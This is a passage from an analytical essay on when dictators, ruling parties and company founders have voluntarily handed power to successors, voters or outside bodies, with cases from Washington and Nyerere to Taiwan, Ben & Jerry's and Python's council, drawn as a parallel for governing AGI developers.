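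| Retirements removed | Number left | Share of 111 exits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17% |
| Four rulers facing defeat or collapse (Kaunda, Bignone, Jaruzelski, Kriangsak) | 15 | 14% |
| Eight whose terms were fixed or temporary (Castelo Branco, Médici, Videla, Odría, Hu Jintao, Moi, Rawlings, Surayud) | 7 | 6% |
| One who was seriously ill (Fidel Castro) | 6 | 5% |
| Three who kept much of their power (Deng Xiaoping, Raúl Castro, Nazarbayev) | 3 | 3% |

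Some of these judgments are debatable. A few of the eight with fixed terms could probably have stayed longer, but they belong with the evidence on term limits. The three remaining cases are Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria, Than Shwe of Myanmar and José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola. Only Obasanjo handed power to the winner of a competitive election.

The list also misclassifies one voluntary exit. It records Pedro Aramburu of Argentina as killed in office, but its own dates show that he ruled from 1955 to 1958 and died in 1970. He held an election, did not run in it, and handed power to the winner. Counting him, four of the 111 rulers left voluntarily, or just under 4%. Six times as many died of natural causes in office.

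The 126 rulers held power for a combined total of roughly 1,800 years. By the list's own count, they retired voluntarily at a rate of about 1% a year, similar to the rough rate at which dual-class companies without a corporate parent unify their shares. By the stricter count, one ruler retired voluntarily for every 450 years of rule.

Two of the best-known retirees, Léopold Senghor of Senegal and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, are missing from the list. Adding only these two would bias the rate upward, because the list also omits rulers who never retired, such as Zia-ul-Haq of Pakistan, who died in office in a plane crash in 1988.

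Newspaper obituaries suggest a slightly higher rate. Among 297 dictators who held power at some point between 1945 and 2008 and have since died, about 7% stepped down completely voluntarily. About 22% did so partly voluntarily, for example by accepting an election defeat that they could probably have overturned by force. Even the 7% may be too high, because the voluntary group appears to include Phaedon Gizikis of Greece, who invited civilians back into government in 1974, days after his regime's coup in Cyprus had provoked a Turkish invasion.

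*Only In It for Power and Wealth?* (Thorsen 2020) defines a ruler's retirement as voluntary only if nobody forced him out and he could have stayed longer without a high risk to his life or well-being. For the retirement to count as evidence that he was not motivated by money, he must also have received no large payment and kept no large businesses. Applying this definition requires knowing what would have happened if he had stayed, which is easier to judge case by case.

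### Departures that transferred power

George Washington gave up power twice. In December 1783, he resigned as commander of the army that had won American independence. Some of his officers had considered defying Congress earlier that year, but most of the soldiers had since gone home, and it is unclear whether he could have ruled by force. It is clearer that he could have kept power in 1796, when he declined to seek a third term as president. The Constitution did not yet limit re-election, and every elector had voted for him in both previous elections.

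Washington's second departure passes all four tests for a real handover. He could almost certainly have stayed, and he retired to his estate without trying to return. John Adams, his vice president, narrowly won an election that Washington did not control. But Washington gave up much less than a dictator would have. He already shared power with a Congress and courts he could not overrule. He also died in December 1799, so he gave up less than three years in office. His example may have mattered more than the time he gave up, because no president won a third term until 1940.

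Senghor had more to lose. He had been president of Senegal since 1960, had spent years restricting rival parties, and had won another five-year term in 1978. The economy was in trouble, but no rival was close to removing him when he resigned at the end of 1980, aged 74. A 1976 constitutional amendment required the prime minister to complete the term of a president who left early, so his successor was Abdou Diouf, whom Senghor had appointed prime minister.

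Senghor therefore passed power to his chosen successor, Diouf, rather than to a broader institution. But he also gave up the leadership of the ruling party, so Diouf could govern without him, and moved to France. The year after Senghor left office, Diouf abolished the cap on the number of political parties, but voters did not remove Senghor's party from the presidency until 2000, almost two decades after he left.

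Nyerere gave up office before he gave up control. He resigned as president of Tanzania in 1985 after more than two decades, with no serious threat to his position. Tanzania had only one legal party, which chose the only candidate for president, and Nyerere remained its chairman until 1990. The chairmanship gave him a way to influence his successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, or even block his renomination.

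Mwinyi still had real power. In 1986, he agreed to an economic program with the International Monetary Fund, whose conditions Nyerere had long resisted. Nyerere did not take back the presidency. He spent much of his retirement in his home village and remained influential until his death in 1999. He left voluntarily, but his departure took at least five years to complete, and voters could not choose between parties for the presidency until 1995.

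### Keeping some power as insurance

Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in March 2019 after almost three decades. The constitution exempted him from its term limit, so he could have run again. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the speaker of the Senate and a longtime ally, became president. But Nazarbayev remained leader of the ruling party and chairman of the Security Council, a post that a 2018 law had given him for life. The American Foreign Policy Council classed his resignation as voluntary retirement but noted that he "still retains significant influence and power."

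Nazarbayev lost most of that power in 2022. In January, protests over fuel prices turned violent across the country, and more than 200 people died. Tokayev took over the Security Council and then the party, and the authorities arrested the head of the intelligence service, a close ally of Nazarbayev. Voters later approved a new version of the constitution that left out Nazarbayev's special status. A court also jailed one of his nephews, but Nazarbayev himself remained free.

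He gave up the presidency voluntarily, but he probably lost the rest of his power unwillingly. Unlike a founder's super-voting shares, which a court will protect, his remaining powers depended on officials and soldiers who could switch their loyalty to the new president. Keeping some control after leaving office may therefore protect a ruler only temporarily.

José Eduardo dos Santos could have sought another five-year term as Angola's president in 2017, because a new constitution had reset his term count. Instead, he let the ruling party nominate his defense minister, João Lourenço. Dos Santos stayed on as party leader for another year. He had been traveling to Spain for medical treatment, so poor health may partly explain his decision not to run.

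When José Eduardo dos Santos left Angola's presidency, his daughter Isabel ran the state oil company and his son José Filomeno ran the national investment fund. His successor, João Lourenço, dismissed Isabel within two months and José Filomeno soon afterwards. In 2020, a court sentenced José Filomeno to five years in prison over a $500 million transfer from the central bank, but Lourenço pardoned him in 2024. Angolan courts also froze assets belonging to Isabel, who denies wrongdoing. Dos Santos moved to Spain and died there in 2022 without facing trial.

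Lourenço presented these actions as a fight against corruption, while the family called them persecution. Either way, another ruler might conclude that retiring would endanger his relatives even if he stayed safe himself. The value of leaving (L in the earlier inequality) must therefore include what he expects to happen to them. The case also shows that choosing a successor from one's own party gives limited protection, since the new president may gain support by acting against the old one.

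### What makes retirement more likely

A ruler with a strong party behind him may find it safer to leave than one who rules alone. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish rule by a dominant party or by the military as an institution from personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified military can constrain the dictator. They found that about 55% of leadership changes in autocracies left the same regime in place. Their preliminary evidence suggests that dictators are less likely to be punished when their regime survives or becomes a democracy than when a new dictatorship replaces it.

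A personalist ruler has often weakened the organizations that could protect him after he leaves. He is also under less pressure to leave, because his allies have become too weak to remove him. Svolik argues that rulers who reach this point usually lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle, such as death, foreign invasion or a popular uprising. When such a ruler retires, the choice is more clearly voluntary, but there are strong reasons to expect this to be rare.

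Military rulers can return to their barracks, where they still have colleagues and weapons to protect them. Eleven of the 19 voluntary retirees on the Council's list were career military officers. But according to Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, military regimes fell from 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to less than 10% by the time the essay appeared. A voluntary retirement rate based on the whole postwar period may therefore be too high for today's dictators.

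A settled succession rule has mixed effects on a ruler's willingness to retire. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Elizabeth Stein found that dictatorships with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts, perhaps because ambitious insiders preferred to wait their turn. Rulers who are safer in power could be less inclined to retire. But a succession rule also makes leaving safer, because rivals have less reason to fight over the succession or to treat the former ruler as a threat.

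Guinea shows what can happen without an effective succession rule. Like Nyerere's Tanzania, it had a ruling party and a legislature, but these did little to constrain its president, Ahmed Sékou Touré. He ruled for 26 years and died of a heart attack in March 1984. Soldiers seized power about a week later, before the party had installed a permanent successor. In Senegal, by contrast, the constitution specified who would replace Senghor. These cases suggest that a succession rule can make a departure orderly, but not that it makes a ruler willing to leave.

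Such rules also depend on people who can enforce them. Hu Jintao handed over the leadership of China in 2012 and 2013 after two terms. His successor, Xi Jinping, had the presidential term limit removed in 2018 and stayed in office. The limit had applied to both men, but the party's other leaders were unable or unwilling to enforce it against Xi.

Leaders may also be more willing to leave office if they expect a career afterward. Baturo argues in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* that this prospect is an important influence on whether they leave. Obasanjo went on to win Nigeria's presidency in an election 20 years after he gave up military rule. Cause and effect are difficult to separate, because leaders who leave peacefully are also more welcome in universities, businesses and international organizations.

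A ruler's sincere commitment to a cause is less reassuring than it may seem. Nyerere was a committed socialist, and his convictions may have helped him leave. But a ruler who wants power to improve the world can always find more improvements to make. Thorsen expects voluntary retirement to be rare even among ideologically motivated dictators, since leaving reduces their power to carry out their ideas.

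### Paying leaders to go

In 2006, the Sudanese-British telecommunications entrepreneur Mo Ibrahim announced a prize intended partly to make retirement more attractive to African leaders. His foundation pays each winner $5 million over ten years and originally promised another $200,000 a year for life after that. A candidate must have led an African country, won office democratically, served within the constitutional term and left office in the previous three years. The prize committee must also judge the candidate's leadership to have been exceptional.

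A hostile new government cannot simply cancel the prize, as it could a successor's promise, because a private foundation abroad pays the money. But the committee chooses a winner only after the leader has left, and it made no award for eight of the 14 years from 2007 to 2020. A president who thinks he has a 25% chance of winning can expect an average of $1.25 million, spread over ten years.

This money might matter to a president living on an official salary, but it is small compared with what some rulers' families can earn from political power. *Forbes* once estimated the fortune of Isabel dos Santos, daughter of Angola's former president, at more than $2 billion. Requiring a democratic election also excludes most of the dictators whose departure would bring the greatest change.

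Five of the six winners had reached term limits: Festus Mogae of Botswana, Pedro Pires of Cabo Verde, Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger. Some of them might have been able to break those limits, but the prize did not lead them to leave earlier than the limits required. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, the first winner, could lawfully have run again in 2004, but in 2001, five years before the prize existed, he had announced that he would not.

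The list of winners therefore provides no evidence that the prize has persuaded anyone to retire. The prize could still have influenced leaders who hoped to win but did not, or given the winners another reason to obey the limits. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the change in how often African presidents overstayed after 2006 with the change in other regions. This would be weak evidence, because courts, opposition parties and foreign donors also changed over the same period.

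A guaranteed payment to any dictator who left would be a stronger incentive than a prize he will probably not win. It would also reward people for seizing or abusing power, and might encourage others to do the same. The foundation avoids this problem by restricting the prize to elected leaders with good records, but those leaders probably need the least persuading to leave.

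## Rulers who gave power to voters and parliaments

When a dictator retires, the next leader often governs by the same rules. A developer that placed AGI under a broader institution would make a bigger change, because different people would choose who controls it. The closer parallel is a ruler who lets voters or a parliament choose the government, knowing they may choose someone else.

Most leadership changes in autocracies do not lead to democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* traces 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its rules for choosing leaders and policies, including the unwritten rule about which group the leaders come from. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of those led to another autocracy, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. Fewer than a quarter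 of leadership changes therefore led to democracy.

That figure includes rulers whom opponents forced out, so it overestimates how often rulers choose democracy. Preliminary evidence in the same paper suggests that democracy is less likely to follow when a regime ends by force or violence, or when its leader had ruled with few constraints.

### Did rulers mean to give up power?

In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined how democracy began in each country since 1800. He started with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions of democratization and dropped 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. He wrote histories of the other 270, using more than 2,000 sources.

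For each episode, Treisman asked whether the ruler had made a mistake, meaning that another feasible course would have given him a better expected result. He looked for ten types of mistake, such as calling an avoidable election or starting a war and losing it. If at least one "probably" contributed to the outcome, he classified the episode as democratization by mistake. Otherwise, he called it deliberate if the leader was still in power when the reforms were announced, and unavoidable if someone had already replaced him.

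On average across the eight definitions, 74% of democratizations followed a mistake, 23% were deliberate and 3% were unavoidable. The table shows how the 74% figure changes with the method.

| Version of the count | Share attributed to mistakes |
|---|---|
| Average of eight definitions | 74% |
| Definition with the lowest share | 67% |
| Definition with the highest share | 85% |
| Only well-documented episodes | 81% |
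| Only democracies that lasted | 77% |
| Only mistakes within three years of the change | 71% |
| Episodes between 1828 and 1926 | 59% |
| Episodes since 1963 | 79% |
| Mixed cases counted as deliberate | 55% |

The last row is calculated from Treisman's other figures. In 19% of democratizations, he found both a mistake and good evidence for one of five theories of deliberate reform, and he counted these cases as mistakes. Counting them as deliberate instead would raise the deliberate share from 23% to 42%, so this rule affects the result more than the choice of definition does.

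The standard for a mistake may also be too easy to meet. Treisman's list of mistakes includes conceding or repressing too much or too little. A ruler who lost power will usually have done something that looks unwise in hindsight, which may be why so few episodes count as unavoidable. However, Treisman found at least two mistakes in half of the episodes, so rejecting one mistake would often leave the classification unchanged. A research assistant who independently coded 14 episodes agreed about all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes. But the assistant used the same sources and rules, so their agreement does not test whether the rules are right.

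A ruler who fell through bad luck or bad judgment did not give up control voluntarily, so the difference between the two matters little for judging promises. The 23% matters more, but it could be too high, because it includes leaders who acted under foreign occupation or international pressure and may have had little choice. It could also be too low, because it leaves out cases in which a dictator mistakenly picked a successor who then chose democracy.

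If at most 22.5% of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy, and rulers chose 23% of those democracies, then at most about 5% of the changes led to a democracy that a ruler had chosen. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that cover different periods and define democracy differently.

### Fear of revolt

In a 2006 book, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites share power to prevent a revolution. Suppose an elite has wealth of 100 and sees a 50% chance of a revolution that would take all of it. If the elite refuses to share power, it will have 50 on average. If voters in a democracy would tax away 30, the elite is better off holding elections and keeping 70.

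The elite would prefer to promise the protesters 30 and keep its power. But the protesters know the elite could break this promise once the protests end. Giving them the vote is more convincing because they can use it later to enforce the deal. Democracy therefore solves the commitment problem that makes it so hard to pay a dictator to leave, except that here the promises in doubt are the ruler's own.

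Treisman found that mass unrest preceded 75% to 84% of democratizations, depending on the definition. But only 4% to 6% also met the theory's other conditions: the protesters had economic demands, the reforms committed the elite to redistribution, and the protests then died down. South Africa's 1994 transition fit the theory best.

Treisman's essay *Democracy by Mistake*, published in Asterisk, explains why the share falls so far. In almost half the episodes with mass unrest, the protesters overthrew the ruler and his successors introduced the reforms. In more than a fifth, the protests were about something other than redistribution, such as election fraud or a lost war. A looser theory, that rulers share power because they fear any kind of unrest, would fit more cases. But a ruler who gives up power for this reason may not have been able to keep it, so many of these cases would not be voluntary.

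### Expecting to win

Slater and Wong (2012), in *Conceding and Thriving*, offer nearly the opposite explanation. Unlike an army, which has to leave government when it allows democracy, a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. Some parties may therefore accept democracy because they are strong.

Slater and Wong argue that a ruling party is most likely to accept democratic reform just after it has passed its peak, a moment they call the "bittersweet spot". The party still expects to win, but an election setback, economic crisis, wave of protest or warning from a foreign ally has shown that its dominance is fading. A party at its peak sees no reason to change, while one that waits too long may expect to lose and face punishment. The party's leader must also decide that reform is the best way to stay in power. Slater, Wong, Rachel Beatty Riedl and Daniel Ziblatt later applied a similar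 argument to nineteenth-century Europe and to Ghana.

The theory explains why a strong party might take the risk, but is less useful for predicting when one will. In 2012, Slater and Wong thought Singapore's ruling party was ideally placed to concede after mild losses the year before, but it has not done so. Reform from strength can also go wrong. A University of Toronto summary of their 2022 book describes democratic experiments in Indonesia, Thailand and Myanmar as "less successful and more reversible" than those in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

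A party that expects to win elections is also promising less than it may appear to, because it gives up its guarantee of power but expects to stay in power. The main test of its promise is whether it steps down after losing.

### Taiwan, Spain, Chile and Bhutan

Taiwan is the best example of a ruling party that reformed while it was still strong. The Kuomintang had ruled under martial law since 1949, but its electoral dominance began to weaken in the early 1980s. Its leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, tolerated a new opposition party in 1986 and lifted martial law in 1987. After he died the next year, his successor, Lee Teng-hui, continued the reforms. The Kuomintang won the first full legislative election in 1992 and the first direct presidential election in 1996, then lost the presidency in 2000.

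The Kuomintang faced growing demands for reform, but according to an Inside Story review of Slater and Wong's book, Asian rulers who took this path did not believe that revolution or collapse was close. That counts against the theory of revolt. Treisman's account is harder to reconcile with Slater and Wong's, because he lists Lee among leaders whose colleagues wrongly trusted them to preserve the system. Angry party veterans expelled Lee after his presidency. Both accounts may be right, since Chiang could have chosen reform from a position of strength while many of his colleagues never agreed to go as far as Lee did.

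In Spain, the dictator Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and expected him to preserve the regime. Juan Carlos became king in 1975 and appointed Adolfo Suárez as prime minister the next year. Suárez persuaded Franco's parliament to vote 425 to 59 for free elections. Spain held them in 1977, and a new constitution in 1978 left the king with a largely ceremonial role.

Treisman classifies Spain as democratization by mistake because Franco misjudged both King Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez. But the reforms began after Franco died, and the people then in power chose to give it up. Strikes and demonstrations pressured them, which gives the theory of revolt some support. Treisman, however, says the king wanted to save the monarchy and thought it needed modern political institutions. Suárez's new party won the first two elections, so he also had some reason for the confidence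 that Slater and Wong describe.

Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, never meant to give up power. His 1980 constitution required a plebiscite in 1988 on whether the military's candidate should rule for eight more years. Pinochet was the candidate and lost by 56% to 44%. Other members of the junta said that he demanded a state of emergency and they refused. His team had also made fraud difficult, because they had seen how a rigged election disgraced Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986.

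Neither theory of deliberate reform fits Chile well. Pinochet had scheduled the plebiscite before large protests began earlier in the decade, and he had survived them. Like the parties in Slater and Wong's theory, he expected to win, but he was trying to extend his rule. The plebiscite resembles a founder's sunset clause because Pinochet accepted the limit when it was years away. It held because other commanders were able and willing to enforce it.

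Bhutan's king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, faced much less pressure than any of these rulers. In 1998, he gave the daily work of government to ministers elected by the National Assembly and allowed the assembly to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He ordered work on a constitution in 2001 and abdicated in favor of his son in 2006, aged 51. Bhutan elected a new National Assembly in 2008, although many citizens said they preferred royal rule. Voters replaced the governing party at the next election, in 2013.

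Fear of revolt does not explain well why Bhutan's king gave up power, since no mass movement was close to overthrowing him. Nor does confidence in a ruling party, since he had no party to lead to victory. The collapse of Nepal's monarchy between 2006 and 2008 might have encouraged him to finish his reforms, but he had begun them years earlier. He probably expected the monarchy to remain popular. His government had also driven roughly 100,000 Nepali speakers out of the country in the early 1990s, so many likely opponents could not vote.

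Bhutan's reform was also less complete than the others by some measures. In Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"*, it meets five of the eight definitions of democratization but neither of the two that require a high final democracy score. Taiwan's 1992 reform and the transitions in Spain and Chile meet all eight.

### Constitutions that protect former rulers

Many rulers write the rules of the democracy that replaces them. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, found that 66% of new democracies between 1800 and 2006 inherited a constitution written under dictatorship. They classify constitutions by when they were adopted, so the 66% figure does not measure how much each one protected the old regime.

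Some of these constitutions protect former rulers by banning trials for past crimes or guaranteeing the property of the regime's allies. Others ban opposition parties, give the army its own courts, or draw electoral districts that favor the old elite. Many also require a supermajority for any amendment, which makes the other protections hard to remove.

Chile's constitution reserved nine Senate seats for appointed members. In 1989, the coalition that had opposed Pinochet won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but that was only 22 of 47 overall, so it could not pass laws without help from the other side. Chile did not abolish the appointed seats until 2005. Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998, which let him threaten a government that tried to prosecute him.

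New governments often leave such rules in place even when they dislike them. Changing them may require votes from the old regime's supporters. Albertus and Menaldo argue that breaking them openly could make other groups fear for their own rights. An open breach could also give the army a clear signal to act together. A constitutional protection is therefore more credible than a successor's personal promise, as long as the former ruler still has allies who can defend it.

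The protection seems to work. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo studied transitions between 1875 and 2004 and found that dictators who left their own constitution in place were less likely to face severe punishment. This could be partly because a dictator strong enough to impose a constitution is also harder to punish, but they still found the difference after using statistical methods intended to correct for this.

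Inherited constitutions that protect the old elite disadvantage everyone else. Albertus and Menaldo argue that these constitutions help explain why democracies, on average, redistribute no more than autocracies do. They find that democracies with these constitutions include ordinary citizens less in decisions, although they score well on checks and balances. In their account, Sweden became highly equal only after it removed the last of the advantages that its old elite had written into the rules.

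Their example of South Africa is less convincing. They link the country's extreme inequality to the 1994 settlement, which gave the apartheid-era ruling party a place in government and protected the jobs of soldiers, police and civil servants, most of them white. But an elected assembly replaced the interim constitution in 1996, and high unemployment and the poor schooling that apartheid left behind would probably have kept inequality high under any constitution.

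Protections can also leave former rulers strong enough to return to power. Myanmar's army gave itself 25% of the seats in parliament, exactly enough to block changes to the constitution. This reserved power may have made the army willing to allow elections. The army let an elected government take office in 2016, then overthrew it in 2021.

### Which handovers were real?

The table applies the four tests for a voluntary handover to the main cases.

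| Case | Could they have stayed? | Did real power move? | Did a broader institution receive it? | Was it hard to take back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, over more than a decade | Yes | Yes |
| Spain | Probably, for a time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | No | Mostly | Yes, with limits | Yes |
| Bhutan | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Probably |

Taiwan, Spain and Bhutan pass all four tests, although each has a weakness. Taiwan's Kuomintang did not have to accept defeat in a presidential election until 13 years after it lifted martial law. In Spain, growing unrest might eventually have forced the king to give up his powers. Bhutan's constitution lets parliament and voters remove the king, but he still has great personal authority and commands the army, so a future king might be able to regain control. Spain's handover has faced the hardest challenge of the three: in 1981 officers seized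 its parliament, and Juan Carlos ordered the army to stay loyal to the elected government.

The rulers in these three cases also had good reason to expect a comfortable future, and none had to rely only on a successor's goodwill for it. The Kuomintang expected to keep winning elections, and both royal families expected to keep their thrones.

These are famous cases, so three out of four is not a general success rate. If Treisman's 23% applied to all 270 episodes, rulers would have chosen democracy about 62 times since 1800. Some of those rulers acted under foreign occupation or because they feared a revolt, but cases like Spain would add a few. That probably leaves a few dozen voluntary handovers to voters or parliaments in more than two centuries.

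## Owners and governments that handed control to an outside body

Unlike a ruler who gives power to voters, a founder who wants to give a company to a broader institution usually has to create the recipient, and she can design it so that she stays in charge. The recipient is usually a foundation, which has no owners and holds property for a purpose written into its charter, or a trust, whose trustees hold property in much the same way.

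Suppose the hypothetical founder with 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes gives all her shares to a foundation. At most dual-class companies, super-voting shares become ordinary ones when their holder transfers them, so the foundation might receive only 13% of the votes. Control would then pass to the other shareholders, regardless of the foundation's charter. To give the foundation control, she needs either a company charter that lets it keep the extra votes or a majority of the company's shares.

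After a founder gives her voting shares to a foundation, her influence depends mostly on who appoints the trustees. Suppose she picks only the first five, one retires each year, and the others choose the replacement. After three years, most of the trustees will be people she did not choose, though her appointees will have had a large say in choosing them. The charter can instead let a court, a ministry or the employees appoint trustees. If she keeps the power to rewrite the charter or dissolve the foundation, she can take the votes back.

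### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Foundations own companies most often in northern Europe, and Denmark has the best data. In *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) count about 1,600 Danish firms that foundations control in a given year. After excluding financial firms and very small ones, they followed 394 of these firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other companies. So even in Denmark, foundations own less than 1% of companies above the minimum size, but those companies average 817 employees, compared with 38 for the others.

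Founders who transfer a firm to a foundation give up ownership irrevocably, and the foundation cannot dissolve itself while its purpose remains valid, unless it goes bankrupt. Foundation-owned firms also seem to last longer than others. Thomsen and colleagues report that 1.5% of them closed or disappeared through mergers, compared with 2.8% of other firms. These appear to be annual rates, since the measure is defined year by year. At those rates, about 14% of foundation-owned firms and 25% of the others would disappear within ten years.

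Compared with family firms, foundation-owned firms had no statistically reliable advantage in yearly closures, although a separate estimate of survival by company age favored them. Founders may also give foundations their soundest companies, which would have lasted anyway. Draheim and Franke (2017) found that German foundation-owned firms financed themselves more conservatively than similar firms and had slightly weaker financial performance.

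These studies are good evidence that a gift to a foundation is hard to reverse, but weaker evidence that control moves to outsiders, since members of the founding family stay on the boards of many of these foundations. An industrial foundation's main purpose is usually to preserve the company, so its trustees and managers rarely have to choose between the mission and the business.

### Zeiss and Patagonia

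In 1891, the physicist Ernst Abbe voluntarily transferred his share of Carl Zeiss's optics firm in Jena, Germany, to the Carl Zeiss Foundation, along with his stake in a related glassworks. He had set up the foundation in 1889, a few months after Zeiss, his partner, died. Zeiss's son Roderich gave up his own share in return for compensation, which made the foundation the optics firm's sole owner.

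Officials of the Grand Duchy of Saxe-Weimar, the small state that included Jena, chose the people who would supervise the company. But Abbe kept a lot of influence by staying in management until 1903, two years before his death, and by writing the foundation's statute of 1896. The statute gave workers pensions and paid holidays and limited top managers' pay to ten times the average worker's. His successors had to follow these rules long after he left.

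The foundation protected the company from Abbe's heirs but not from governments. In 1948, the authorities in the Soviet occupation zone nationalized the Jena works, and the foundation continued in West Germany with a separate Zeiss company. The two businesses reunited after the Cold War. The science ministers of two German states now administer the foundation, and its statute bars it from selling its shares in the main optics and glass companies.

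In 2022, Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the American clothing company Patagonia, gave up his family's ownership of the company, worth about $3 billion, but kept the family in charge. The family put the voting shares, 2% of the total, into the new Patagonia Purpose Trust and gave the other 98%, which carry no votes, to an environmental nonprofit called the Holdfast Collective. The nonprofit receives the profits that the company does not reinvest, which Patagonia expected to be about $100 million a year.

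The family cannot take the shares back, but Patagonia said the family would choose and oversee the trust's leaders, guide the nonprofit's work and keep its seats on the company's board. The Chouinards therefore gave up almost all their ownership but very little control, whereas a founder who converts her super-voting shares and keeps her stock gives up control but not ownership. The trust may become a broader institution if people the family did not choose later come to run it.

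American law makes the Danish model harder to copy. Since 1969, tax rules have generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares, though Congress added a narrow exception in 2018. That may be one reason Patagonia used a trust and a different kind of nonprofit.

Abbe and Chouinard also had an advantage over most founders of large technology companies, because they had no outside shareholders who would lose money if the new owner put its mission ahead of profit.

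### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and controlled it through dual-class shares after it went public. By 1999, its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The next year, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $43.60 a share, or $326 million in total (Unilever, 2000). The founders sold their control, and Unilever agreed to share part of it with an independent board.

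The agreement divided power between Unilever and the company's board (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. The board had 11 seats, nine of them for independent directors who elected their own successors. These directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block some of the chief executive's decisions, including decisions about how others used the company's trademark. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

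The Ben & Jerry's board was meant to be permanent. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time of the sale as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008, for instance, the board objected to a plan to close a factory in Vermont, and by the board's account Unilever dropped it.

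The arrangement broke down in 2021, when the board decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in response. In 2022, Unilever overrode the board by giving the company's Israeli licensee permanent rights to keep selling there. The directors sued, and in a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect their authority over the social mission.

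They sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza. They later added that it had blocked criticism of President Trump and forced out a chief executive who cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring the company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose board was supposed to restrain the owner. The limit counted years already served, so it ended the terms of the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. By late January 2026, six of the board's eight members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

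The directors argue that disqualifying them was a way to remove them without the majority request that the sale agreement required. On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively". But he let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules, so the court could still find that Magnum broke the agreement.

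Magnum acted before that decision. Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signaled that it would replace the foundation that distributes its charitable grants. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen says the company appointed the directors improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the sale agreement. In September, Magnum accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behavior as chair. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they set out to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights.

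The existing foundation also depended on the owner for money, having received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years. In July 2026, it said it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless it won in court, according to FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations amid Magnum Ice Cream Company dispute*. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to providing funding. Cohen now campaigns to "free" the company, but he has no vote.

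Fried and Reiter blame the independent directors for much of this. They know of only three companies whose investors accepted self-appointed guardians with a mission sharply opposed to the investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the guardians at Ben & Jerry's hurt Unilever's investors and also defeated their own purpose, because the ice cream stayed on sale in the settlements. They point out that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. But its shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after an unrelated attempt to buy a large consumer health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

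The events of 2022 and 2025 suggest that the directors had too little power against the owner, although Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated" because investors had no agreed way to dismiss them. The directors could choose their own successors, but the owner chose the chief executive, provided the money and could change the bylaws. The board had stayed independent for twenty years mainly because the owner accepted it. Once the owner decided to fight, the directors had little except a contract, and they lacked the right to enforce most of it on the company's behalf.

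### Python's elected council

The programming language Python is a much smaller but clearer case. Its creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final say over changes to the language for almost three decades, with the half-joking title of "benevolent dictator for life". In July 2018, after a bitter argument over a new piece of syntax, he announced that he was giving up the role, without naming a successor or proposing a system to replace him.

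Python's core developers, the volunteers and company employees who maintain the language, compared several proposals and voted in December for a five-member council. They elect the council after each major release and can dismiss its members by a two-thirds vote. No more than two members can work for the same employer.

Van Rossum's handover meets all four tests for a voluntary one. He was tired of the hostility, but nobody had the power to dismiss him. A council elected by the developers took over his final say, and he cannot overrule it. He could return only by election, as he did when he won a seat on the first council in early 2019. He withdrew from the next election, and the system has continued without him.

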